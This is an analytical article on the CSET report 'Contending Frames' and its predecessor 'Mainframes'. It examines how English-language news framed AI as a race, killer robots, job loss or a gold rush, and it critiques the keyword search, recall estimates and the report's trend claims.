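# CSET's "Contending Frames" report on how the news describes AI competition

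## The report, its predecessor and the four storylines

*Contending Frames* (2021) is a short study of how news outlets write about artificial intelligence (AI). Andrew Imbrie, Rebecca Gelles, James Dunham and Catherine Aiken wrote it at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. They searched 7.9 million English-language articles from 2012 to 2020 for four storylines: AI as a race, AI as a source of killer robots, AI as the end of human work, and AI as a gold rush. The race storyline was clearly the most common, with about as many uses in 2020 as the other three combined. But more than 95 percent of the articles that mentioned AI used none of the four.

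Imbrie was a senior fellow at CSET, Gelles and Dunham were data scientists there, and Aiken was acting director for data science. They worried that a press preoccupied with competition could make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI standards, testing and safety. Yet Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* later named CSET, which the foundation Open Philanthropy funded, among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's view of AI as a race with China.

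"Contending Frames" calls its storylines frames. A frame is a recurring way of describing an issue that selects what the issue is about and what someone should do about it. In April 2018, for example, Google employees asked their managers to drop Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse video. Two reporters could frame this event differently and both be accurate. One could write that engineers were refusing to help build weapons that may one day choose their own targets, and readers would think about bans. The other could write that an American company's staff were holding back their own military while China pressed ahead, and readers would think about catching up.

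*A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026) cites media scholars' complaint that some definitions of "frame" are "too loose to have practical value", and borrows four tests from the communication researchers Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson. A frame should have recognisable ideas and wording, journalists should commonly use it, readers should be able to tell it easily from other frames, and people besides the researcher should be able to see it. The wording test matters most for a study like CSET's, because a search program can find only wording.

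### The quarrel over the "AI arms race"

People were already arguing about the race storyline when CSET began counting. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set a goal of leading the field by 2030, as Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recalled in *Killer Apps* (2019). Headline writers used Cold War language. *Wired* published "For Superpowers, Artificial Intelligence Fuels New Global Arms Race" in August 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* "The New Arms Race in AI" the following March, and Bloomberg "China is Winning a New Global Arms Race" in November 2018. As a rough measure of the phrase's spread, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding reported that month in *Beyond the AI Arms Race* (2018) that "AI arms race" had fewer than 300 Google results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by the time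 they wrote. Politicians and policy scholars used similar language. Andrew Yang said in a 2019 Democratic presidential debate that the United States was potentially losing the AI arms race to China, and an essay from Harvard's Belfer Center described AI as a race that the country "can and must win".

The most common objection to the "arms race" label was that AI is not a weapon. Elsa Kania raised it in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018), published on the defence news site Defense One. Kania pointed out that AI is a loose name for many techniques. An army may use them for logistics and predictive maintenance as well as for drones, and the same techniques disrupt the labour market at home. The label also suggests the wrong remedy, since in Kania's view traditional arms control was unlikely to work on a technology that private companies develop largely in the open and that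 spreads easily.

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) found it far from clear what "winning" at machine learning would mean for a country, since it is a set of tools with uses as varied as recognising objects in photographs and generating symphonies. They expected AI to improve drones and battlefield awareness only incrementally for the foreseeable future. They also thought that a government that sees an arms race will be slower to share data and software for common problems such as pandemics and disaster response.

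Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding focused on the facts in their review of *AI Superpowers*, in which the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee predicted that China would soon match or overtake the United States. They thought Lee overrated China's advantages. For example, China's much-cited $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, less than half of what Samsung spent on its chip business in 2017 alone. Data about Chinese consumers may help a company predict which news stories they will read, but such data have much less bearing on the military balance.

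CSET took up a different worry, that the label could help bring about what it describes. Heather Roff, a researcher at Cambridge, wrote in an article that describing the competition in military terms could produce policies that "escalate rivalry between states and increase the likelihood of actual conflict" (quoted in Mecklin's *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, 2019). Scharre described one way this could happen in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published a month after *Contending Frames*. Governments that believe their rivals are about to field AI systems may cut corners on testing, and the resulting unsafe systems could have accidents that escalate a conflict.

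These critics objected to what the term "arms race" adds to the idea of rivalry, but none denied that the rivalry existed. Kania wrote that there was clearly military competition among the great powers, and Pascal and Hwang wanted the United States to outpace its adversaries in military AI.

Crispin Rovere, an Australian public servant, professional poker player and former doctoral candidate in strategic studies, thought "arms race" was exactly the right term. He made the case in *Explained: The Artificial Intelligence Race is an Arms Race* (2020), in *The National Interest*. He set aside machines with general intelligence and reasoned from games. AI had beaten the best humans at chess and Go, where both players see the whole board, and then at poker, where they do not. Rovere argued that real life differs from a game of uncertainty only in its "degree of resolution", so a system that can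 master poker can, given enough detail, master defence planning and eventually command in war. He concluded that between two equal superpowers, "the one with the slightly worse AI loses every battle".

The argument depends mostly on the step from poker to war, which is its weakest part. Poker has fixed rules, and a program can replay it any number of times. Someone who simulates a war has to supply the rules, and if those are wrong, a trillion simulations will be wrong in the same way. Rovere's own examples also don't support the phrase "every battle", since the program AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess engine, and drew the other 72. Still, I think the essay is most useful for identifying a point on which the disagreement depends.

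If AI gives a decisive edge in war, "arms race" is a fair description of AI competition, whatever the technology's other uses. Pascal and Hwang's argument depends on their 2019 expectation that the edge would be small and gradual.

### *Mainframes*, the 2020 study

Reading newspapers can't settle that, but it can show how widely the race storyline has spread. In August 2020 CSET published *Mainframes: A Provisional Analysis of Rhetorical Frames in AI*, by the same four authors. They asked how well the arms-race headlines represented elite opinion, on the theory that language both reflects attitudes to AI and influences what national leaders do. They wrote that the arms-race narrative "obscures more than it reveals" about which uses of AI deserve priority.

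They searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 in three outlets: the news agency Reuters, Defense One, and *Foreign Affairs*, an American magazine of international relations. Ghosh and Loustaunau, who worked under contract to CSET on software to automate the search, explain in *RheFrameDetect* (2021) that these outlets were chosen because they offered global coverage and a mix of news, commentary and opinion, with more consistent editing than speeches, blogs or social media.

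What the authors looked for was the Competition frame, their label for text that describes AI development as a race between two or more actors, whether states or companies. They recognised five kinds of language:

- military competition ("arms race")
- historical competition ("Cold War" or "Sputnik Moment")
- territorial competition ("supremacy in Europe")
- competition for resources ("battle for talent")
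- any other competition ("two-man contest" or "AI rivalry")

The report's definition of competition is much wider than the arms-race narrative, in which states, above all the United States and China, race for military or strategic superiority in AI. It includes a sentence about the Chinese company iFlyTek beating Facebook and IBM in speech-processing contests. It also includes one about China "outpacing" other countries in 5G, the mobile network standard, because outpacing implies that someone else is falling behind. It excludes a company "besieged" by the American government, since only one side is acting, and a "trade war" outside a discussion of AI. The labellers sometimes stretched the definition further, and in one passage they marked the word "competition" where it referred to a timed, scored contest for robots.

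Analysts at CSET identified the frame in a small first batch of articles, and the contractors developed a written guide from these. The commercial firm SPi Global then labelled about 19,000 documents, including 10,000 from the news database LexisNexis. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the documents and agreed on 97 percent of articles and 87 percent of paragraphs. The article figure slightly overstates the labelling's reliability because only about 7 percent of the articles on AI contained the frame. Two people who each picked 7 percent at random would agree about 87 percent of the time (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07).

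Ghosh and Loustaunau also give the labelled counts for each outlet. The share in the third column below is the second column divided by the first.

| Outlet | Articles mentioning AI | Of these, with the Competition frame | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 3,496 | 249 | 7.1% |
| Defense One | 537 | 43 | 8.0% |
| *Foreign Affairs* | 55 | 1 | 1.8% |
| Total | 4,088 | 293 | 7.2% |

*Mainframes* is mostly a study of Reuters, which supplied 86 percent of the articles and 85 percent of those that used the frame. *Foreign Affairs* supplied only one example in eight years, too few to show a trend.

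The main finding was that the number of articles with the Competition frame had grown since 2012, while its prevalence, meaning its share of all articles mentioning AI, peaked in 2015. The share could fall while the number rose because coverage of AI was growing too. If articles with the frame double while articles on AI triple, the share falls by a third. "Contending Frames" concluded that reporting had become "more sophisticated and diverse". That may be right, but a falling share only means that articles without the frame increased faster, which could also happen if outlets published much more routine company news.

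"Contending Frames" also sorts the articles by purpose. Some writers use the frame to motivate a change of course, as when the former deputy defence secretary Bob Work said that China's advances should be a "Sputnik moment" for the United States. Others use it to explain how the world is, and others critique the frame itself, as Kania did in Defense One. The count therefore includes articles that argue against the frame. Explanation was the most common purpose, though motivation and critique took a growing share. Both were more common in Defense One, which carries opinion pieces, than in Reuters. In the United States, the people who most often used the frame to motivate came from the technology sector, the Senate and the Department of Defense. Abroad, they came most often from the French and Russian governments. The companies that appeared most often alongside the frame were American, Japanese,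 Finnish, Indian and Chinese.

### The four frames

The earlier study tracked one frame in a newswire and two specialist publications, so readers can't judge from it whether 7 percent is a lot, and they learn little about what people read elsewhere. For the follow-up, Imbrie and colleagues looked at AI coverage across a much wider range of outlets, picked three more frames and searched LexisNexis for all four. They wanted a mix of security and economic themes, and of hopeful and fearful ones.

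The Competition frame has the same definition as in *Mainframes*. *Contending Frames* illustrates it with a CBS News story headlined "U.S. and China battle for technological supremacy", which is as close as the frame gets to the pure arms-race narrative.

The Killer Robots frame covers weapons that select and attack targets without human supervision. CNN's "US general warns of out-of-control killer robots" reported a warning from General Paul Selva, then America's second-highest-ranking officer, to keep the ethical rules of war in place. Some people who use this frame object to such weapons as a threat to humanity. Others doubt that a machine can judge a situation well enough to obey the laws of war, or ask who would be held responsible for an unlawful killing.

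In the World Without Work frame, AI replaces human labour instead of assisting it. The example is the *New York Times* article "A Machine May Not Take Your Job, but One Could Become Your Boss". The first half of the headline makes it a slightly awkward choice, but the article later suggests that AI might replace managers as well as the rank and file. The frame covers a wide range of forecasts. Some writers expect new jobs to make up for some of the lost ones, while the historian Yuval Noah Harari foresees a "global useless class".

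The Economic Gold Rush frame covers text in which AI brings large gains in productivity and wealth, as in *Nikkei Asia*'s "Cashing in on artificial intelligence". Such texts often compare AI to electricity, and some quote the highest growth estimates without the caveats. This frame differs from the Competition frame because everyone can get richer, whereas in a competition one side's lead is a disadvantage for the other. A single text can use more than one frame. Lee's *AI Superpowers*, for example, describes a struggle between China and the United States and also forecasts mass unemployment, so it could be quoted to illustrate at least two of the four.

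"Contending Frames" also mentions four further "proto-frames" but does not count them: Eye in the Sky, about surveillance and intelligence work; Speeding Bullet, about AI speeding up war and decision-making; Wolf in Sheep's Clothing, about bias; and House of Cards, about systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions.

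## How the articles were searched and what the search missed

To count the four frames, Imbrie and colleagues turned each one into a list of words and searched a news database with the lists. This kind of count takes little work, and anyone who runs the same program on the same articles will get the same result. But the researchers' own spot check suggests the program found only about half of the articles that used a frame.

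### From 7.9 million articles to 3,207

The articles came from LexisNexis Metabase, a commercial collection of news text. The authors kept English-language articles published from 2012 to 2020 by American national outlets, trade publications and newswires. They used only sources in LexisNexis's top two ranks, which cover the leading international, national, business and regional outlets. That left 7.9 million articles from 325 sources. The newswires include press-release services, so the collection mixes journalism with text that companies write about themselves.

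Next, the authors kept every article containing "artificial intelligence" or "AI", which left 125,567 articles, or 1.6 percent of the total, from 285 sources. This step excludes any article that mentions only "machine learning" or "autonomous weapons", however strongly it uses a frame, but keeps one that lists AI once among the features of a new phone.

They then searched the AI articles for the words of each frame:

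| Frame | Some of the search terms | Where the terms had to appear | Uses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Sputnik, foreign adversary, arms race, battle, competition, conflict, rivalry, superiority, strategic advantage | Within 20 characters of a mention of AI | 1,702 |
| Killer Robots | killer robots, slaughterbots, autonomous weapons, laws of war, human control, autonomy, existential risk | Anywhere in an AI article, except that "ban" and "prohibition" had to be near a mention of AI | 480 |
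| World Without Work | global useless class, mass joblessness, livelihoods, fourth industrial revolution, winners and losers | Anywhere in an AI article, except that "displace" and "replace" had to be near "job" | 688 |
| Economic Gold Rush | productivity dividend, AI revolution, golden opportunity, labor productivity improvement | Anywhere in an AI article | 670 |

The four counts add up to 3,540, but the program flagged only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent of those mentioning AI. "Contending Frames" counts an article once for every frame it uses, so the 40 articles that used both the Competition and Economic Gold Rush frames appear in both rows. Since the totals differ by 333, at most 333 articles, about a tenth of those flagged, used more than one frame.

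The 2.6 percent would be higher if CSET had left out articles that barely discuss AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) started from the same two search terms and collected 48,201 articles from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. A language model then named each article's three central topics, and AI was among them in only 8,924 articles, or 19 percent. Some of the false matches were about Air India. If the same share held in CSET's collection, about 23,000 articles would be about AI, and the flagged articles could be as much as 14 percent of those. This is only a rough guide because the outlets and years differ.

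The rule for Competition is also much stricter than the other three. A long article can mention AI in its first paragraph and "livelihoods" in its last and still count as World Without Work. Competition presumably has a tighter rule because "battle" and "conflict" appear in so much news. A stricter rule lets in fewer wrong cases but misses more real ones, so the four counts aren't fully comparable.

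Several of the looser search terms show what an article is about but little about how it frames the subject. The Killer Robots list includes DOD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. An article would therefore match if it quoted an official citing the directive to reassure readers that people will stay in charge. A promise of "human control" would match too. "Existential risk" puts an article about a runaway superintelligence under Killer Robots even if it never mentions a weapon. Automated work often has this weakness. In *Media Framing* (2024), Otmakhova, Khanehzar and Frermann surveyed 152 papers on computational framing research and judged that 42 percent neither had a basis in framing theory nor analysed framing in real situations. They considered most of these papers closer to the study of topics or opinions.

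"Winners and losers" is another doubtful term, since financial writers use it to describe shares. Seeking Alpha, a website for investors, published 107 of the 688 World Without Work articles, more than any other source. Some of those may be stock tips, though investors also write about automation.

Imbrie and colleagues dropped at least one search term, "terminator", because it produced too many false positives, even though the word appeared in 71 of the articles they counted as Killer Robots. But they do not report the precision of the terms they kept (the share of flagged articles that truly use the frame).

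### Three passages under the 20-character rule

Three or four short words fit in twenty characters. The table below applies the Competition rule to three pieces of text. The first is from the CBS News story that the authors use to illustrate the frame. The second is from an article that Ghosh and Loustaunau reproduce in their paper on automating the search, and the third is invented.

| Text | Characters between AI and the competition word | Flagged? | Uses the frame? |
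|---|---|---|---|
| "an all-out artificial intelligence arms race between the two countries" | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| "Artificial Intelligence in the cloud. It is arguably the biggest battle" | 42 | No | Yes |
| "Doctors are using AI in the battle against cancer" (invented) | 8 | Yes | No |

The second passage describes Amazon, Microsoft and IBM spending billions on cloud services. Human labellers marked "biggest battle on the internet" as the Competition frame, but the search could not match "battle" across the sentence break. Even the headline of the CBS story, "U.S. and China battle for technological supremacy", would not match the search by itself because it doesn't mention AI.

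The search can also miss text that describes a race without using any of the expected words. In another of Ghosh and Loustaunau's examples, a commentator talking about AI says that Amazon "is so far ahead of everybody else". A person would recognize this as describing a race, but the sentence contains none of the competition terms that Imbrie and colleagues print. Those terms include "arms race" but not "race" alone or "supremacy". Imbrie and colleagues describe them as examples and refer readers to their code on GitHub for the full search patterns.

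Sentences like the invented one could inflate the count. "The battle against" is a common phrase in writing about disease, and companies had good reason to use it in 2020, when they were offering AI tools against Covid-19. Unless the full search patterns exclude such phrases, some of the Competition articles from that year will be about medicine.

### How many articles the search missed

Imbrie and colleagues knew that 2.6 percent might look low, so they sampled 250 articles to see what the search had missed. They found "only six" that the search arguably should have flagged. Most of the others used a different frame, advertised a product or mentioned AI in passing.

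Six in 250 sounds like a small error. But it is 2.4 percent, and the program had flagged only 2.6 percent in the first place, so it may have missed nearly as many articles as it found. The authors don't do this calculation, but their figures allow it:

- Articles not flagged: 125,567 − 3,207 = 122,360
- Articles missed: 2.4 percent of 122,360 ≈ 2,937
- Recall, the share of articles truly using a frame that the search found: 3,207 ÷ (3,207 + 2,937) ≈ 52 percent

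For the second step, the authors write in a footnote that they sampled "from this set", which could mean the unflagged articles or all the articles mentioning AI. The unflagged articles seem more likely, because a random 250 from the whole collection should include about six that the program had flagged, and the authors mention none. The choice hardly affects the results, since the other reading gives about 3,014 missed articles and also a recall of 52 percent.

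The sample size matters much more. Six cases in 250 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 5.1 percent for the true rate, which implies between 1,350 and 6,300 missed articles and a recall of 34 to 70 percent. These figures also depend on every flagged article having used a frame. If a quarter of them were false hits like the cancer sentence, the central estimate of recall would fall to 45 percent.

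Adding the missed articles to the flagged ones gives about 6,100, or 4.9 percent of articles mentioning AI. "Contending Frames" states that more than 95 percent used none of the four frames, which is still barely true on this estimate. At the upper end of the interval, the share without a frame would be about 92 percent.

The spot check is too small to confirm the ranking of the frames. Each of the six missed articles represents about 490 in the full collection, which is more than the total Killer Robots count. "Contending Frames" doesn't report which frames the six used. If three had used World Without Work and none had used Competition, the corrected count for World Without Work would be about 2,150, well above Competition's 1,702. Nothing suggests that this happened, and the strict 20-character rule makes it more likely that Competition lost the most articles.

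### What human readers found

For their earlier work on the Competition frame, the authors had 10,000 LexisNexis articles that people had read and labelled, and they drew on that work to develop their search terms. Running the finished search on those articles would have been a better test, but they publish no precision or recall figures for this frame.

Ghosh and Loustaunau report that the labellers found 9,984 of the 10,000 articles discussed AI, and 649 of those contained the Competition frame. That is 6.5 percent, almost five times the 1.4 percent that the keyword search found. If the labellers' rate held for the whole collection, about 8,200 articles would use the frame, and the search would have caught at most 21 percent of them.

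Part of the gap must come from missed wording of the kind described above. Some could come from the choice of articles, since neither CSET's brief nor Ghosh and Loustaunau's paper explains how the 10,000 were chosen. The labelled articles also stop in 2019, but this can't explain much of the gap, because the keyword search found the frame in 1.3 percent of AI articles in 2020, close to its average for the whole period.

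The labellers also had a broader idea of competition. Besides the robot contest, they marked a passage in which a small web developer is "growing its leadership in Artificial Intelligence". That passage has only one actor, though the written guidance called for at least two. A keyword search is arguably right to skip this sort of company boilerplate.

The 250-article check also suggests that fewer than 6.5 percent of AI articles used the Competition frame. At 6.5 percent, the authors should have found about 13 missed examples in their sample, but they found six for all four frames together. Chance alone would produce a number that low only about one time in 40, so either the two collections differed or the authors judged articles more strictly than the labellers. The true share is probably between 1.4 and 6.5 percent. If all six missed articles had used the Competition frame, the central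 estimate would be 3.7 percent.

The two labellers agreed on 97 percent of articles, but 87 percent agreement would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, giving (97 − 87) ÷ (100 − 87), or about 0.77. When one labeller marked an article, the other marked it too about four times in five. This is respectable for a judgement about rhetoric, though weaker agreement than the 97 percent figure suggests.

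The agreement figure for paragraphs is odder, because it matches what random marking would produce. The labellers marked 1,032 of the roughly 15,000 paragraphs in the 649 LexisNexis articles, or 7 percent. Random marking at that rate would again give 87 percent agreement, the same figure Ghosh and Loustaunau report. But the labellers probably did better than chance, because a program trained on their marks could predict them quite well, and it couldn't have learned to predict random ones. The 87 percent probably has some other basis, such as only those paragraphs that at least one person marked, but Ghosh and Loustaunau don't explain how they calculated it.

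The average article with the frame had 23 paragraphs, and fewer than two of them contained it. So an article may count as an example of the race storyline because of a single sentence.

### Software that learns from the labels

Ghosh and Loustaunau built their own system, RheFrameDetect, to replace keyword lists with programs that learn from labelled examples. It first classifies whether an article contains the Competition frame, then looks for the paragraphs where the frame appears. They scored it with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and is low if either is low.

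The best F1 for whole articles was 0.33. One of the two programs that reached this score found a quarter of the articles with the frame, and half of the articles it flagged didn't have it. Of the lower-scoring programs, one found two-thirds of the articles with the frame, but five out of six of its flags were false. Another made no false flags but found only 1 percent of the articles. The task is hard partly because these programs reduce an entire article to a few hundred numbers, so a single remark about a race in a 23-paragraph article is easily lost.

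The best system scored an F1 of 0.81 on paragraphs and found 87 percent of the framed ones. But Ghosh and Loustaunau tested this step only on articles that people had already identified as containing the frame. On new articles, the system would first have to find the ones with the frame. It would miss three-quarters of those, so overall it would find only about a fifth of the framed paragraphs. The keyword search did about as well, if the labellers' 6.5 percent is the standard.

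These results date from 2021, and researchers have since turned to newer language models. *Retain or Reframe?* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.77 for a model that sorts sentences from news articles into general frames such as economics and morality. In *Computational frame analysis revisited*, Kunjar, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that people were consistently better at analyzing frames in coverage of the 2022 mpox epidemic than the GPT and Claude models tested.

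### Outlets missing from the database

The search couldn't find articles from *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *MIT Technology Review* or *The Verge*, because LexisNexis didn't carry them. The *Journal*'s absence is awkward because it published one of the three arms-race headlines that CSET's *Mainframes* cited as a reason to study the subject. Imbrie and colleagues acknowledge that adding or removing sources would change their results, though they couldn't estimate by how much or in which direction, and they advise some caution.

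CSET also searched only American sources. Piper and Pearman found that North American articles about AI from 2022 to 2024 emphasized risk more than articles from the other three regions did, and emphasized cooperation and competitiveness less. Those articles are later than CSET's, and Piper and Pearman looked for the moral of each story rather than its frame, but their results are still a reason not to assume that CSET's counts describe news coverage worldwide.

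LexisNexis adds and loses outlets over time, which affects the trends, and Imbrie and colleagues did not adjust for this. Suppose a set of outlets publishes 10,000 articles mentioning AI in a year, and 200 of them, or 2 percent, use a frame. The next year these outlets publish the same numbers, but the database adds a business wire with another 10,000 articles, of which 50 use the frame. The share falls to 1.25 percent, although no journalist has changed how they write. Imbrie and colleagues confirm that some of the outlets they counted appear only in 2020. They write that their main conclusions are "robust to this choice", but they don't print the figures without those outlets.

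## What the counts show

The Competition frame led on every measure that Imbrie and colleagues published. Over the nine years, their search found it about two and a half times as often as the runner-up, World Without Work. In 2020 alone, they found 728 uses of the Competition frame and 734 of the other three frames combined.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 | Year the share peaked |
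|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% | 2015 |
| World Without Work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% | 2015 |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% | 2018 |
| Killer Robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% | 2015 |

The search probably missed about half of the articles that used a frame, so the true shares are likely to be higher. The gap between World Without Work and Economic Gold Rush is too small to mean much.

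### When each frame peaked

In 2015 Killer Robots was almost as common as Competition, but by 2020 it was the rarest of the four frames. Imbrie and colleagues note that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a ban on such weapons, was very active in 2015. They suggest that an uptick in 2017 could be due to *Slaughterbots*, a short film that went viral after its premiere at a United Nations meeting on weapons. "Slaughterbots" was also one of their search terms, so a review of the film that mentioned AI would have counted toward the frame.

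Economic Gold Rush peaked three years after the others. The authors think this fits the theory that the growing AI business influences how people talk about AI. "Contending Frames" doesn't explain why World Without Work peaked when it did.

The 2015 peaks may rest on few articles, because journalists were not yet writing much about AI. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, charted AI coverage in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* and found very little until 2015, then a steady climb to 2019. Five stories about one campaign would make up 10 percent of an outlet's AI coverage in a year when it published 50 articles on AI, but only 1 percent in a year when it published 500.

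### The people and organisations in the articles

Political leaders and the heads of technology companies were named more often than academics, authors or computer scientists in articles that used a frame. The leaders were mostly Donald Trump, Barack Obama, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin, and the executives were Jeff Bezos, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai and Mark Zuckerberg. Trump was the person named most often in articles about competition and in those about job losses, and Musk was named most often in those about killer robots.

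Imbrie and colleagues aren't sure whether this means that AI has become politicised. They don't report how often Trump's name appears in AI articles that use no frame. That figure would help, since a sitting president is mentioned in a great deal of news.

Competition and Killer Robots articles named Google more than any other organisation, and World Without Work articles named Amazon most. "Contending Frames" states that AI companies "appear in" 41 percent of Economic Gold Rush articles, 36 percent of Competition articles, 32 percent of Killer Robots articles and 26 percent of World Without Work articles. But its table labels the same figures as percentages of organisation mentions, which is a different quantity. If ten articles each name Google and three universities, AI companies appear in all ten articles but make up only a quarter of the mentions.

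The table's label is almost certainly correct. Its categories add up to about 98 or 99 percent for every frame, but shares of articles would add up to far more, because one article can name several kinds of organisation. The share of articles that mention an AI company is therefore unknown, and is probably higher than the text suggests.

Foreign governments made up only 1.4 percent of the organisations in Competition articles, fewer than universities. Companies of all kinds made up 56 percent and American government bodies 17 percent. The low figure for foreign governments could partly come from the way LexisNexis tags names, since its software may treat "China" as a place rather than an organisation. Still, much of what the Competition frame picks up is plainly business rivalry. "Contending Frames" acknowledges this and suggests that future studies separate competition between states from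 companies' competition for talent.

### How much of the text companies wrote themselves

Three press-release wires supplied about 43 percent of the AI articles: PR Newswire (28 percent), PRWeb (10 percent) and Business Wire (5 percent). Imbrie and colleagues give frame counts for these and 18 other outlets. The table below groups the 21 outlets into four types and totals the counts for each. The "all other" row is the remainder.

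| Type of outlet | Competition | World Without Work | Killer Robots | Economic Gold Rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press-release wires | 509 | 78 | 36 | 301 |
| Business and investing (*Forbes*, Seeking Alpha, Morningstar, TheStreet.com, *Investor's Business Daily*) | 523 | 229 | 63 | 291 |
| General news (*The New York Times*, CNN, CNN International, *U.S. News & World Report*, Fox News, *The Boston Globe*, *The Christian Science Monitor*, *Slate*) | 327 | 251 | 247 | 48 |
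| Technology and politics (*CIO*, ZDNet, *Wired*, *CQ Roll Call*, *Politico*) | 139 | 33 | 48 | 26 |
| All other outlets | 204 | 97 | 86 | 4 |
| Total | 1,702 | 688 | 480 | 670 |

The wires account for 30 percent of the Competition uses and 45 percent of the Economic Gold Rush uses. Without them, the totals are 1,193 for Competition, 610 for World Without Work, 444 for Killer Robots and 369 for Economic Gold Rush. Competition still leads, but Economic Gold Rush falls from third to last. "Contending Frames" describes Economic Gold Rush as the second most common frame in 2020. It might rank lower that year without the wires too, but the report doesn't give the yearly counts by outlet needed to check.

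Press releases don't explain the Competition frame's lead and, if anything, dilute it. Press release wires carried about 54,000 of the 125,567 AI articles (43 percent), and 0.9 percent of those used the frame, compared with 1.7 percent of the other 71,600 or so.

The wires supplied only 11 percent of World Without Work uses and 8 percent of Killer Robots uses. Companies had obvious reasons not to write that their products would eliminate jobs or kill people. Vicsek and colleagues found a similar tilt in newspapers. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71 percent mainly stressed benefits, compared with 12 percent of articles that quoted nobody with such a stake.

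### Did general-audience outlets converge on competition?

Imbrie and colleagues' boldest inference is that outlets for foreign policy specialists grew more varied after 2015, while those for general audiences "appear to have converged around the Competition frame". They suggest that tougher talk among specialists between 2012 and 2015 may have encouraged a wider public to see AI as a competition.

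If general outlets had converged in this way, the Competition frame should have made up a growing share of the coverage. The published figures allow a rough check. If 728 uses were 1.3 percent of the AI articles in 2020, there were about 56,000 articles that year, which leaves about 69,600 for 2012 to 2019. Subtracting the 2020 uses from the totals gives the earlier counts.

| Frame | Uses, 2012–2019 | Share of AI articles, 2012–2019 | Share in 2020 |
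|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 974 | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 387 | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Killer Robots | 384 | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 333 | 0.5% | 0.6% |

Competition's prevalence hardly changed. Its share of all frame uses rose from 47 percent (974 of 2,078) to 50 percent (728 of 1,462), but only because the Killer Robots frame became less common. Without Killer Robots, Competition's share fell from 57 to 53 percent.

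The figure of 56,000 articles is a little suspicious. It is nearly half of the nine-year total and more than six times the average of the earlier years, yet Vicsek and colleagues found that AI coverage in the three newspapers they studied fell after 2019. They counted only articles with AI as a main subject, so both results could be right. But much of the jump may come from outlets that entered the database in 2020, which would weaken the comparison with earlier years.

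The outlet counts also fit the convergence claim badly. In the eight general-news outlets, Competition made up 37 percent of frame uses (327 of 873), a smaller share than in any other group. It was the most frequent frame in only three of the eight. *The New York Times* used Killer Robots more often than Competition (121 times to 105), as did *Slate* and *The Christian Science Monitor*. CNN International and Fox News used World Without Work most. These counts cover the whole period, so they can't show whether an outlet was moving towards Competition.

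The other half of the claim concerns specialist outlets, but most of the evidence for it came from Reuters, which isn't one. By Ghosh and Loustaunau's counts, Reuters supplied 85 percent of the earlier study's Competition articles, and CSET itself called Reuters a "global news outlet" in 2020. The decline in share after 2015 therefore happened mostly at the kind of outlet that is supposed to have converged.

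Competition's share peaked in 2015 in both studies, and Imbrie and colleagues describe the second result as "consistent with our initial study". This timing is also a problem for the view that the idea of an AI race spread from specialists to everyone else, because the share should then have peaked later in the general press.

In its defense, "Contending Frames" qualifies its claims with "appear to have", "perhaps" and "may have", and advises caution about the choice of outlets. It also reports that Competition's share was higher in 2020 than in 2012. An average for 2012 to 2019 hides that rise, because coverage was growing and the later years probably dominate the average. Some readers may also care more about the number of articles than the share, and the search found 728 Competition articles in 2020, compared with an average of about 122 a year before that.

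These points do support the claim that Competition remained the most common frame while Killer Robots declined. But a rise that had ended by 2015 in both collections doesn't show that the general press and specialists moved in opposite directions.

### From threat to opportunity

Imbrie and colleagues also infer that threats dominated early discussion of AI and that opportunities became prominent only later. The Killer Robots frame did fade, but the rest of the evidence is weaker. Economic Gold Rush was already past its peak by 2020, and that year the two clearly threatening frames, World Without Work and Killer Robots, were still used more often together (397 times) than Economic Gold Rush (337).

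General readers also saw little of it. Press-release wires and business or investing outlets accounted for 592 of its 670 uses (88 percent), and the eight general-news outlets accounted for 48.

Studies of later coverage have found mixed results. Vicsek and colleagues had students code 208 articles published from July 2021 to June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. Two of their three newspapers, the *Journal* and the *Post*, were among those missing from LexisNexis. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 percent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 percent.

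That small lead for optimism came entirely from the *Journal*, which published 100 of the articles and stressed benefits in 58 percent of them. In the *Times* and the *Post* combined, 46 percent of articles were mainly about costs and 34 percent were mainly about benefits.

Few of the articles made grand promises about AI, and only five of the 208 mentioned mass job losses. The most common complaint, in 53 percent of the articles, was that AI didn't work well enough. About a quarter raised worries about power and regulation, and a similar share raised bias and inequality. None of the four frames covers these complaints. The closest matches are House of Cards and Wolf in Sheep's Clothing, two of the proto-frames that "Contending Frames" didn't count. So journalists may have been at least as worried about AI as before, but about different problems.

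Piper and Pearman found that the lessons in North American stories about AI from 2022 to 2024 stressed risk more than the lessons in stories from other regions. By their estimate, a North American article had a 33 percent chance of being negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in China, India and the Middle East.

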